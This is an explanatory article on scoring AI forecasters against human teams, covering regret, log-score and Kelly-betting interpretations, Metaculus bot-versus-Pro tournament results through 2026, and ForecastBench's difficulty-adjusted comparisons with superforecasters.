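Choosing the comparator in advance, such as a team of ten Pros or a panel of superforecasters, removes this problem. Regret can then be negative, zero or positive, and zero means that the AI and the comparator did equally well.

The AI's expected regret against a human team equals its expected regret against the oracle minus the team's, because the oracle's loss cancels. Nobody can observe how far either side is from the true probabilities, but we can estimate from their scores which is closer, and by how much. If the expected regret against the team is negative, the AI's probabilities are on average closer to the true ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

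A team's forecast is a single number, usually the median of its members' probabilities, and its loss differs from the members' average loss. Metaculus ranks participants by peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. This is the same as comparing the forecaster with the geometric mean of the others' probabilities.

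For example, suppose three Pros give the actual outcome of a question 90%, 60% and 30%. The team forecast, their median, is 60%, but their geometric mean is only 54.5%, because low probabilities pull a geometric mean down strongly. An AI that gives the outcome 58% scores about +6 against the average Pro and about −3 against the team. Both scores are correct, and a headline could report either as a comparison with professional forecasters. The peer score also depends on who else entered, so +10 among weak bots doesn't mean the same as +10 among Pros.

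### Regret as odds

The exponential of the AI's regret is the probability the human team gave the actual outcomes divided by the probability the AI gave them. In the example, the human team gave the five outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.181. The AI gave them 0.7, 0.8, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.97, which multiply to 0.155. The ratio is about 1.17, and its natural logarithm is the regret, 0.159. Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*, also write regret as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

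Statisticians use likelihood ratios to update beliefs. Someone who started with even odds on whether the human's or the AI's probabilities were the true ones should now give the human's a 54% chance. That is hardly any evidence, as one would expect from five questions. In practice neither set of probabilities is exactly right, so the ratio measures which set fitted the outcomes better, not the chance that the human is the better forecaster.

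Multiplying the probabilities is safe if each forecast is made after the previous question has resolved, because the forecaster has already taken the earlier answers into account. If the questions overlap, multiplication treats them as independent, so two questions about the same election may count one surprise twice and make the likelihood ratio look more decisive than it should. Metaculus typically gives a question less weight when it is highly correlated with others in the same tournament.

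Regret also measures a difference in data compression. Without any forecasts, recording five yes-or-no answers takes 5 bits. An ideal code built from the human's probabilities would need about 2.46 bits, and one built from the AI's would need 2.69. The difference of 0.23 bits is the regret of 0.159 nats converted to bits.

### Regret as winnings

Regret also measures how much richer one forecaster would become than the other by betting. The Kelly rule sets the size of each bet so as to maximise the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. For a contract that costs m and pays 1 if the answer is Yes, a bettor who believes the probability is p, and p is above m, stakes a fraction

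(p − m)/(1 − m)

of their wealth on Yes. If p is below m, they stake (m − p)/m on No. In both cases, Beygelzimer and colleagues show, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/m if the answer is Yes and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it is No.

If two bettors face the same price m, dividing one fortune by the other cancels m and leaves the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. After many questions, the ratio of their fortunes is the exponential of the regret.

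Suppose the human and the AI each start with $100, and every contract in the example costs 50 cents. On question 1 the human stakes 60% of the money on Yes and the AI stakes 40%. The answer is Yes, so the human now has $160 and the AI has $140. After five questions the human has $581 and the AI has $495, a ratio of 1.17. Different prices would change both amounts, and could leave both bettors with losses, but the ratio would still be 1.17.

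Beygelzimer and colleagues also consider a market in which all the traders follow the Kelly rule and bet only against one another. The price that balances supply and demand is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Traders who gave the actual outcome a high probability gain wealth, and so have more influence on the next price. The traders' shares of the wealth change exactly as the weights in a Bayesian mixture do, so the market price is a Bayesian mixture. Its total loss therefore exceeds that of any trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is the share of the wealth that the trader started with. For N equally rich traders this is ln N again. If the human and the AI from the example started with $50 each and traded only with each other, the human would finish with $53.96 and the AI with $46.04.

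Actual trading profits match regret much less closely. Traders pay fees, and a large bet moves the price. Many also bet only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, because betting the full amount makes their wealth swing widely. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that betting a fraction is equivalent to betting the full amount on a belief closer to the market price. A trader who believes 80%, sees a price of 50% and bets half the Kelly amount behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor who believes 65%. That trader's profits would reflect the skill of a forecast that blends the trader's belief with the market price.

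Metaculus once based its prizes on a similar calculation. In tournaments that ended before March 2024, a forecaster's share of the prize money was proportional to the exponential of their total log-score difference from the median of the other forecasters, multiplied by the proportion of the questions' lifetime they had covered. Metaculus now uses the square of a forecaster's summed peer scores, and pays nothing if the sum is negative.

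### Metaculus's head-to-head score

Metaculus compares its bot team with its Pro team by a head-to-head score. For a question that resolves Yes, the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

and for one that resolves No it uses the two probabilities of No. Since regret on the question is the logarithm of the same ratio turned upside down, the head-to-head score is −100 times the regret. A positive score means that the bots did better. The factor of 100 is there for readability, because Metaculus found in a survey that most people preferred scores that go to 100.

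For the five questions in the example, the AI's head-to-head scores against the human team would be −13.4, +13.4, +5.4, −28.8 and +7.5, averaging −3.2. Dividing a published average by −100 and multiplying by the number of questions converts it back into cumulative regret, which here is 0.159 nats, as before.

The conversion is different for numeric questions. Metaculus limits probability densities to between 0.01 and about 35, so the largest possible difference in log score, multiplied by 100, is about 816. Metaculus lists a maximum peer score of 408 for these questions, which implies that it halves the difference. It calculates head-to-head scores in the same way as peer scores, so the head-to-head score on a numeric question should be −50 times the regret rather than −100 times. A published average over mixed questions is then only roughly proportional to the average regret, because numeric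 questions get half the weight of the others.

On binary questions, Metaculus accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so a single question can add at most 6.91 nats of regret, or 691 points. By contrast, Wilson put the bot team at −0.26 for summer 2026, which is a regret of 0.0026 nats per question, ignoring the adjustment for numeric questions. Pros who gave every actual outcome 60.2% and bots who gave it 60% would produce the same gap.

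### Why the ranking stays the same

Subtracting a comparator's loss might seem to change who comes first, but it cannot do so if everyone answers the same questions. If forecasters A and B have total losses L_A and L_B, and the comparator's loss is L_C, the difference between their regrets is

(L_A − L_C) − (L_B − L_C) = L_A − L_B.

When two forecasters' regrets against the same comparator are subtracted, the comparator's loss cancels. In the example, a second AI with a total loss of 1.750 would have a regret of 0.043 against the human team, which is 0.116 nats lower than the first AI's. The difference would be the same if the comparator were a market price, the best of several experts or an oracle whose forecasts nobody knows.

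Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) makes this argument for scores that measure an AI's advantage over a market price, and tests it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench with 342 combinations of language model and prompt. The test used the Brier score, to which the same algebra applies. In every round, ranking by advantage over the price gave exactly the same order as ranking by Brier score. The algebra guarantees this when all the models in a round answer the same questions, so the test mainly confirms that they did. Adding a column for "advantage over the market" to a leaderboard therefore does not measure a new skill, and Vaticinus Research advises benchmark designers not to publish such a column as a ranking.

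Regret can be interpreted without knowing how hard the questions were. A regret of zero against ten Pros means that the AI matched them on those questions, whereas a log loss of 0.37 per question doesn't show whether it forecasts well. The distance from zero can also be read as odds or as relative winnings.

Ranking by regret can differ from ranking by loss when forecasters answer different questions. Suppose one AI answers easy questions and averages a loss of 0.20, where the human team averages 0.15. Another answers hard questions and averages 0.60, where the same team averages 0.65. The first AI has the lower loss, but the second has the lower regret. Regret gives the fairer comparison because the team's loss is a rough measure of difficulty. Another approach estimates each question's difficulty from all forecasters' scores and corrects for it. Vaticinus Research proves that after such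 a correction the choice of comparator again does not affect the ranking.

Skipped questions cause a related problem. In Metaculus tournaments, a forecaster's rank depends on the sum of their peer scores, and a question they did not forecast counts as 0, as if they had matched the average forecaster. If the AI in the example had skipped question 4 and received a regret of 0 for it, its total would have been −0.129, so it would appear to have beaten the human team. A fair comparison has to exclude the question for both sides or require a forecast from both.

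### Totals and averages

Cumulative regret can be reported as a total or as an average per question. The total measures how strongly the outcomes favour one side. If an AI's regret is a steady 0.01 nats per question, the average stays the same between 50 and 1,000 questions, but the total rises from 0.5 nats to 10 and the likelihood ratio from 1.6 to about 22,000. The evidence against the AI becomes far stronger, although the AI has not become any worse. The ln N guarantee also applies to the total. Dividing it by the number of questions shows only that the mixture's average regret shrinks towards zero as questions accumulate.

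A running total also shows when the gap opened. In the example, the total was −0.054 after three questions and 0.234 after four, so question 4 alone moved the AI from slightly ahead to clearly behind. An AI with a regret of 0.032 on every question would finish with almost the same total and average, but its losses would be spread evenly. Over a longer tournament, a steady slope suggests a persistent weakness, while a sudden jump points to a single forecast. A change in slope may mark when a bot's maker switched to a newer model.

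Average regret is better than total regret for comparing contests of different lengths. A total of 5 nats over 50 questions is much worse than 10 nats over 500, since the averages are 0.10 and 0.02. The exponential of the average is the typical ratio between the two forecasters' probabilities for the actual outcome. In the example, an average of 0.032 gives a ratio of about 1.03, so the human team's probability was typically about 3% higher than the AI's in relative terms, such as 62% against 60%.

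Totals are also slow to reflect improvement. Wilson reports that the bot team lost to the Pros by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024. A running total that started then would still show a large deficit in late 2026, even though the two most recent seasons were close to even. The average over recent questions is more relevant to the present ability of AI forecasters, and the total over those same questions gives a first idea of how far that average can be relied on.

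## Same questions for both sides: the Metaculus tournaments

Since July 2024, Metaculus has scored a bot team against a Pro team on the same questions in six seasons. The Pros finished ahead every time, but their lead fell from 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer.

According to Metaculus, the FutureEval series also includes a leaderboard of models that all run on one fixed prompt, and a bot contest called MiniBench that runs every two weeks. The Pros forecast some of the questions in the main tournament, which repeats every four months.

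### How a season runs

The spring 2026 season ran from 7 January to 15 April. Every two hours Metaculus opened a question to the bots for an hour and a half. It drew about a third of the questions at random for the Pros, who had three days for each one. The bots' hour and a half came at the end of those three days. This produced 100 shared questions, and Metaculus could score 99 of them.

Both sides had the same deadline. The Pros had time to research a question and argue about it, while the bots had little time but could search the news just before the deadline. Metaculus scores only the forecast that stands when the question closes, so a Pro who settled on 30% on the first day and never came back was relying on older news than the bots. Metaculus hid each side's forecasts from the other, so neither could copy.

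Metaculus launched the first tournament in July 2024 with more than 300 binary questions, each open for 24 hours. Numeric subjects were rewritten as yes-or-no questions about a threshold. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025. By the second quarter of that year, bots had two hours to answer each question and Pros had two days.

After the season, Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros did not receive, 198 of them in spring 2026, and picks the top ten for the bot team. If it ranked them on the shared questions, some would make the team through luck on those questions, and the team's score would be too high. The Pros likewise earned their places through their forecasts on earlier questions.

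On the spring leaderboards, only six of the ten team members were among the ten best bots on the shared questions. Cassi and jonahSingerbot ranked fourth and sixth among bots on those questions but had not qualified for the team. A team picked with hindsight would probably have done better, and since the margin was only 1.25 points, that alone might have put the bots ahead.

Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts into one. On a binary question it takes the median. On a multiple-choice question it takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to sum to 100%, so medians of 50%, 30% and 10% become about 56%, 33% and 11%. On a numeric question it averages the members' probability curves.

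### Why a team has to face a team

Combining forecasts improves the log loss even when no member knows anything that the others don't. The reason is Jensen's inequality, which applies to any function whose graph curves upwards. For such a function, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. The function −ln x curves upwards, so if n forecasters gave the actual outcome probabilities p₁ to p_n,

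−ln((p₁ + … + p_n)/n) ≤ (−ln p₁ − … − ln p_n)/n.

The left side is the loss of the averaged forecast, and the right side is the members' average loss. The two are equal only if every member gave the same probability. The inequality holds on every question, whatever the outcome.

In the earlier example, three Pros give an event probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%. If it happens, their losses are 0.105, 0.511 and 1.204, an average of 0.607, while their averaged forecast of 60% loses 0.511. If it doesn't happen, the Pros lose 1.192 on average and the averaged forecast loses 0.916.

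Suppose three bots give the same three forecasts and the event happens. The bot team's regret against the average Pro is −0.096 nats, a head-to-head score of +9.6, even though each bot only matched its human counterpart. This lead is nearly eight times the margin by which the Pros won in spring 2026. Comparing a bot team with single Pros would therefore overstate the bots' skill.

Jensen's inequality guarantees that an average of forecasts loses no more than its members do on average. Metaculus averages forecasts on numeric questions but takes the median on binary ones, where the guarantee doesn't hold. If three members give an event 20%, 20% and 90% and it happens, the median loses 1.61, while the members lose 1.11 on average. Such cases are the exception because, as Metaculus notes, the median is usually higher than the geometric mean of the members' forecasts, whose loss equals their average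 loss.

Combining forecasts clearly helped the bots in the spring. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while the ten-bot team scored −1.25. The bots also seem to have gained more from combining than the Pros did. On the shared questions, the ten Pros individually averaged about 22.6 peer points per question. The six team bots that ranked among the top 20 individuals averaged about 18.0, and the other four ranked lower. The gap shrank from at least four or five points between individuals to 1.25 between teams. One likely reason is that the Pros see one another's forecasts as they work, so each Pro's forecast already reflects some of what the others know and taking the median adds less.

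Adding bots to a team helps only up to a point. In spring, teams of two to ten bots scored about the same, and the best score came from a team of four. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at about 50 bots. Wilson reports that in summer the team of ten scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A large team generally beats its average member, but each weak entrant lowers that average.

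### Six seasons of head-to-head scores

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score per question, so a negative number means the Pros did better. The 95% confidence interval shows how far luck in the choice of questions and their outcomes could have moved the average. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value. Dashes mark seasons with no question count in Metaculus's season-by-season summaries.

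| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Shared questions scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | – |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | – |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | – |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 93 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | – |

The summer interval comes from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. A two-sided p-value that high means the average is only about 0.08 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 3.2 points. Wilson's separate p-value for the change since spring, 0.784, gives nearly the same standard error. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise, and it is consistent with a true Pro advantage of six points per question.

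In three seasons (Q3 2024, Q1 2025 and Q2 2025), the whole interval lies below zero. The first four intervals overlap so much that Metaculus could not tell whether the bots were gaining or losing ground. It thought a constant true score of about −15 would fit. The two 2026 results clearly differ from these, and the interval for spring 2026 lies entirely above the one for Q2 2025.

### From points to cumulative regret

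The Q2 2025 average converts to a cumulative regret of 18.6 nats over 93 questions (interval about 10.6 to 26.6). The spring 2026 average converts to 1.2 nats over 99 questions (interval about −2.3 to 4.8).

These totals need a correction because numeric questions seem to count at half weight. According to an older version of its scoring FAQ, Metaculus divides the log-score difference by 2 when it calculates Baseline scores for numeric questions, so that numeric and binary questions have similar averages. Baseline scores compare a forecast with chance. The FAQ doesn't state the same division for peer scores, but the next table assumes it and doubles the numeric scores before converting them to regret.

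| Question type | Q2 2025: questions | Score | Regret (nats) | Spring 2026: questions | Score | Regret (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 55 | −14.8 | 8.1 | 63 | −2.51 | 1.6 |
| Multiple choice | 17 | −32.9 | 5.6 | 9 | −5.02 | 0.5 |
| Numeric | 21 | −23.2 | 9.7 | 21 | +3.47 | −1.5 |

The spring row covers 21 continuous questions. Six more numeric questions were apparently discrete, meaning that only a limited set of values could occur.

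The correction raises the regret for Q2 2025 from 18.6 to 23.5 nats and lowers the regret for spring 2026 from 1.2 to about half a nat. The bots did worse than the Pros on numeric questions in 2025 and better in 2026, so halving the scores on those questions made the published results slightly understate how much the bots improved.

Binary questions avoid the problem. The bot team's regret on them fell from 8.1 nats over 55 questions in Q2 2025 to 1.6 nats over 63 questions in spring 2026, or from 0.148 to 0.025 nats per question. The outcomes were about 3,400 times as likely under the Pros' binary forecasts as under the bots' in Q2 2025, and about five times as likely in spring 2026.

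There are also reasons to doubt the bots' numeric lead. Some numeric questions have whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. Some bot makers exploit this by submitting a curve with a spike at every whole number and almost nothing in between. If the spikes cover a fifth of the range, the density at each whole number is five times higher, which lowers the log loss by 1.61 nats without a better forecast of deliveries. Human forecasters draw their curves on a screen and can't easily do this. Metaculus converts such questions to a discrete format when it discovers the problem. Its system also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost all the probability outside the allowed range, so the bots' very worst numeric forecasts never count against them. The interface blocks such forecasts from humans too, but careful Pros are less likely to make them.

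The samples for each type are small, especially the nine multiple-choice questions. Bots did worst on that format in both seasons.

### More wins for the Pros, bigger wins for the bots

In spring 2026 the Pro team scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but their average scores were nearly equal because the bots often won by larger margins.

Suppose ten events each have a 10% chance, and exactly one happens. The Pros give each event 7% and the bots give each one 10%. The Pros win nine questions by 0.033 nats each and lose the tenth by 0.357, so they finish 0.06 nats behind. Overconfident forecasters produce this pattern, but better-informed forecasters also win most questions, so we can't distinguish the two by win rate.

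### Individual rankings

Metaculus also ranks Pros and bots individually on the shared questions, by the sum of their peer scores. In Q2 2025 the ten Pros took the first ten places, and a Metac Bot that used OpenAI's o3 came eleventh. In spring 2026 Pros took the first nine places. GreeneiBot2, which had also won the bot tournament, came tenth, and one Pro came twelfth, behind another bot. Wilson reports that by summer the Pros held the top four places and six of the top ten.

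Missed questions count as zero, so a bot can rank low because of unreliable software as well as poor forecasts. In spring the bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.16 points, a higher average than six of the ten Pros had, but it came fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. The interval for its average runs from 11 to 35, so it may also have been lucky. GreeneiBot2 missed five questions and would have risen to ninth if it had scored its usual average on them.

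Differences between neighbours in this ranking mean little. The top Pro averaged 25.30 (interval 18.87 to 31.74) and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.49 (interval 14.43 to 26.54). Luck also affects a ranking more when it includes many individuals. Still, the number of Pros in the top ten fell from ten to nine and then six, which agrees with the trend in the team scores.

### Why the gap widened and then closed

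Metaculus offered two explanations for the larger gap in early 2025. One was the new question types, since bots found multiple-choice and numeric questions hard. The other was that the Pros had improved. They had worked as a team for several seasons, and those Metaculus asked said learning from one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools. Regret against a human team can rise because the humans get better, even if the AI does too.

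One of Metaculus's own bots gives a rough check on this, because it used GPT-4o throughout. It came 4th of 55 in Q3 2024, 17th of 44 in Q4, 44th of 45 in Q1 2025 and 82nd of 96 in Q2. If its forecasts stayed about as good, the other bots must have improved. But its forecasts may have changed, because OpenAI made small changes to the model and Metaculus changed the bot's news source and prompt. A similar bot that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell much less steadily, from 13th to 42nd, 34th and then 54th.

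The change in the mix of question types explains little of the later improvement. Applying the bots' Q2 2025 scores for each type to the spring 2026 mix gives an average of about −18.7, only slightly better than the −20.03 they actually scored in 2025.

Better models help a simple bot, but not by much. In Metaculus's spring 2026 ranking of the Metac Bots, the bot using GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort came first with 11.32 points per question. The bot using o3, the clear winner a year earlier, came fourth with 8.46, and the two intervals overlap. The improvement against the Pros between the two seasons was nearly 19 points, so newer models in a standard set-up can account for only part of it.

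Metaculus also ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight did better at the higher setting. If the setting made no difference, the probability of this result would be 0.4%, assuming the eight comparisons were independent. They were not fully independent, because they all used the same questions. Changing the search service made no clear difference among eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1.

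Bot makers seem to have learned to get more out of the models. Three of the ten bots in the Q2 2025 team were Metac Bots with the stock prompt, and the spring 2026 team had none. The highest-placed bot in the 2026 team, GreeneiBot2, ran several research processes at once, and its maker says it takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide a question and has a model read them. The ten best-placed makers from outside Metaculus who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for the final forecast, and nine used GPT-5.4. Metaculus tested whether 33 features of the bots correlated with performance. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation, at 0.42, but none of the correlations remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

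### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate tournament in which humans and AI systems compete as individuals. Metaculus (2026) invites forecasters of any experience level to predict new questions each week, with $5,000 in prizes for the autumn season. One season has about fifty questions.

AI systems have risen quickly in these tournaments. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places, and an AI from the forecasting company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. When the Cup ended in September, they held the top two. No AI had won the Cup before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

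A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks the models are close. He has been working with Preseen, so he has an interest in the result, but he compares the Cup to an exhibition match and does not treat it as proof that AI has caught up. He credits the AI systems with doing research that people don't have time for. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's PDFs, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels.

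Unlike the Pro comparison, the Cup compares bots with whoever signs up, which matters for regret. Most entrants forecast few questions, so a high rank among all entrants is easy to misread. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best-placed of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%, but also 33rd of the 54 regulars, who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. In summer 2025, a Metac Bot came 37th of 551 overall and 37th of the 51 regulars.

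Neither side competes as a team, either. An AI that wins the Cup has beaten individual people, while the strongest human opponent in these tournaments is a combined forecast. The winner is also the best of hundreds of entrants, picked after the results are known, so the winning score is partly luck. When de Neufville recorded the standings, the leading bot, laertes, had 660.6 points and the human in second place had 620.6. That 40-point gap is roughly 0.4 nats over the whole season. One forecaster could gain that much on a single question by holding 90% where the other held 60%, if the event happened. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, read the spring standings as a statistical tie because luck plays so large a part, but for the same reason they also fit a moderate lead for either side.

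Metaculus explains that its usual peer score is an average over the whole time a question is open, and that a forecaster scores zero until their first forecast. Forecasters who expect to beat the field therefore benefit from starting early and updating whenever news arrives, which suits software that can check the news at any hour. In FutureEval, only the forecast at closing time counts, so the Pros aren't penalized for being unable to update at all hours.

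### What short questions leave untested

Every FutureEval question has to resolve soon after its season ends. The spring 2026 questions covered events between January and May, and the first tournament's questions all resolved by early October 2024, so the longest possible wait was a few months. If a 2026 tournament asked about 2030, it could not be scored for four years, and by then its bots would be long out of date.

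When a question resolves within a few weeks, it often helps most to find the latest figure and judge how far it can move. A bot can do this well for the average petrol price in April or the temperature ranking of March. Good Judgment has criticised ForecastBench, which also uses short-term questions, arguing that questions a sports database or climate record can settle are unlike the new geopolitical situations and emerging risks its clients ask about. The company sells human forecasts on such subjects, but its criticism also applies to part of the FutureEval question set. Other FutureEval questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March, depend on decisions that no database records in advance.

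It isn't clear whether questions that run for several years would favour bots or humans. There is less current news to find for such questions, which removes one of the bots' advantages, and understanding how institutions behave may matter more. But a bot can search many more historical precedents than a person can. The FutureEval results don't settle this, because none of the questions ran that long.

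The tournaments also provide little evidence about how well either side forecasts rare events. Suppose ten questions each have a true probability of 1%, and the Pros say 1% while the bots say 0.1%, the lowest value Metaculus accepts. There is a 90% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the bots finish 0.09 nats ahead despite underestimating each risk tenfold. If one event happens, they finish 2.2 nats behind. The bots would therefore score better in most seasons, and take a large loss on a single question in the occasional season when a rare event happened.

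## Different questions for each side: ForecastBench

In the Metaculus tournaments, bots and Pros forecast the same questions, so anyone can subtract one side's loss from the other's. This is no longer possible with ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, because its superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, and today's leading AI systems have answered none of their questions. The Institute instead estimates how hard each question was and adjusts both sides' scores for difficulty. Using these adjusted scores, it announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched superforecasters, a conclusion that Good Judgment disputes.

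### How a round works

Every two weeks the Institute's software assembles 500 binary questions. Half are market questions, which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples from September 2025, such as whether US health authorities would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. The other half are dataset questions, which the software writes by filling templates with figures from databases such as Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance and ACLED, a record of conflicts and protests. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain 30-day period than its recent average. A market question needs one forecast, while a dataset question can need up to eight, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

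Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that the software picks the questions ten days before forecasts are due. AI teams receive them at the start of the final day and have 24 hours to answer. On the tournament leaderboard, they may use any tools they like and receive the market price from the day the software picked the question. A new system joins that leaderboard after 50 days, once enough of its questions have resolved. Until then it appears on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions.

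The human forecasts come from the first round. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public, each of whom spent an hour on 20 of 200 questions. They gave 39 superforecasters 20 of the same questions each and nine days to answer them. After about half that time, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer extra questions. On average, eight superforecasters answered each question. Each group's forecast for a question was the median of its members' forecasts.

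In that round, the AI models also answered the questions given to the humans. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096, the public's was 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. The difference of 0.026 between the model and the superforecasters is the Brier counterpart of average regret and is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The scores were partly provisional because, for market questions that had not yet resolved, Karger and colleagues used the squared distance between the forecast and the crowd's latest probability.

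### Correcting for difficulty

This subtraction doesn't work for newer systems, because their questions may have been easier or harder than the superforecasters'. The Institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score.

For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 30% and the answer was Yes, the difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% has a Brier score of 0.36 and an adjusted score of −0.13. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market.

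*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the Institute's code and data, reproduces the superforecasters' published result in August 2026. The table shows the same steps for the best AI system on market questions, made by the forecasting company Cassi AI.

| Step | Superforecasters | Cassi AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score on resolved market questions | 0.0830 | – |
| Average Brier score of the market price on those questions | 0.1003 | – |
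| Adjusted score: the difference between the two | −0.0173 | −0.0220 |
| Add the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769 | 0.0596 | 0.0549 |
| Take the square root | 0.244 | 0.234 |
| Brier Index: subtract from 1 and multiply by 100 | 75.6 | 76.6 |

Adding the average difficulty back returns the result to the ordinary Brier scale. The adjusted score estimates what the forecaster would have scored on a typical set of questions.

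Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute statistically models each Brier score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. The method relies on forecasters who answered questions from more than one round. Here is a simplified example with average Brier scores.

| Forecaster | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
| Older AI model | 0.14 | 0.20 |
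| Newer AI model | – | 0.15 |

The older model did 0.06 worse on the 2026 questions, so the fitted model treats those questions as 0.06 harder and estimates that the superforecasters would have scored 0.16 on them. The newer model scored 0.15, so it ranks ahead of the superforecasters although its raw score is worse than theirs.

The last step, the Brier Index, is newer than the benchmark. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, March 2026) introduced it because few people can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. On this scale, 100 means perfect foresight and 50 is the score of someone who always says 50%. The index isn't a percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is on the right side every time but gets an index of 51.

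They also wrote, incorrectly, that the index is strictly proper like the Brier score. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the forecaster's error in percentage points. Someone who believes 70% expects an index of 58 from saying 70% and 70 from saying 100%, so exaggerating raises the expected index. After a reader pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error and published an addendum explaining why the ranking does not change. The leaderboard takes the square root only after averaging over many questions, which removes nearly all of the incentive to exaggerate.

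A greater practical problem is that index values from different months are not comparable, because the index changes when the pool of questions does. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 on 10 August, although their forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score was the same on both dates. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty in the fourth step, which rose by 37% as harder questions resolved.

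The same step undermines percentage comparisons, because the ratio between two scores depends on a constant they share. The gap between them is still meaningful. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converted the indices of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI back into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error rate was about 50% larger. With August's average difficulty, the same gap of 0.020 would have made the AI's error only a third larger.

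### What the correction assumes

Subtracting the market's Brier score from a forecaster's cancels the unavoidable error in both, so the adjusted score on market questions measures how much closer the forecaster was to the true probabilities than the market was.

The two sides are therefore compared through the market, which is fair only if the market was about equally accurate in both periods. Suppose the squared distance between prices and true probabilities averaged 0.025 on the superforecasters' questions and 0.020 on the AI's. An AI exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would then have an adjusted score 0.005 worse than theirs, which is about as large as the whole 0.0047 difference between Cassi and the superforecasters. If prices had instead become less accurate by the same amount, the AI's adjusted score would be 0.005 better. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so the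 size of this error is unknown.

The mix of questions also matters if it is easier to beat the market on some questions than on others. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that the average forecaster did best against the market when prices were near 50% and worst when they were near 0% or 100%. The difference was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market, but only 0.013 among the 90 strongest entries. Correcting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the mix seems to have hurt their score very little. But this test compares questions by price and would not detect a general change in the accuracy of markets since 2024.

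The comparison on dataset questions is valid only if the models that link the rounds stay equally good. In the simplified example, suppose outdated knowledge caused 0.02 of the older model's decline. The 2026 questions would then be only 0.04 harder, and the superforecasters, with an estimated score of 0.14, would rank ahead of the newer model. The Institute limits this problem by excluding models more than a year past their training cutoff, but it then needs a chain of models, each overlapping with the next, to connect 2024 to the present. If a chain has three links, each with an independent standard error of 0.01, the standard error of the whole comparison is about 0.017.

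The Institute tested its method on simulated data, in which it knew every forecaster's true skill. According to Dominus, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for the unadjusted Brier score. That is good evidence that the correction is better than none. But the dispute over parity is about two close neighbours on the leaderboard, and a high correlation across the whole leaderboard is little evidence that those two are in the right order.

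### From a clear gap to a near tie

The table shows how the gap between the best AI and the superforecasters shrank. The 2024 row gives unadjusted Brier scores on shared questions, and the other rows give difficulty-adjusted scores.

| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 round | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | 0.020 |
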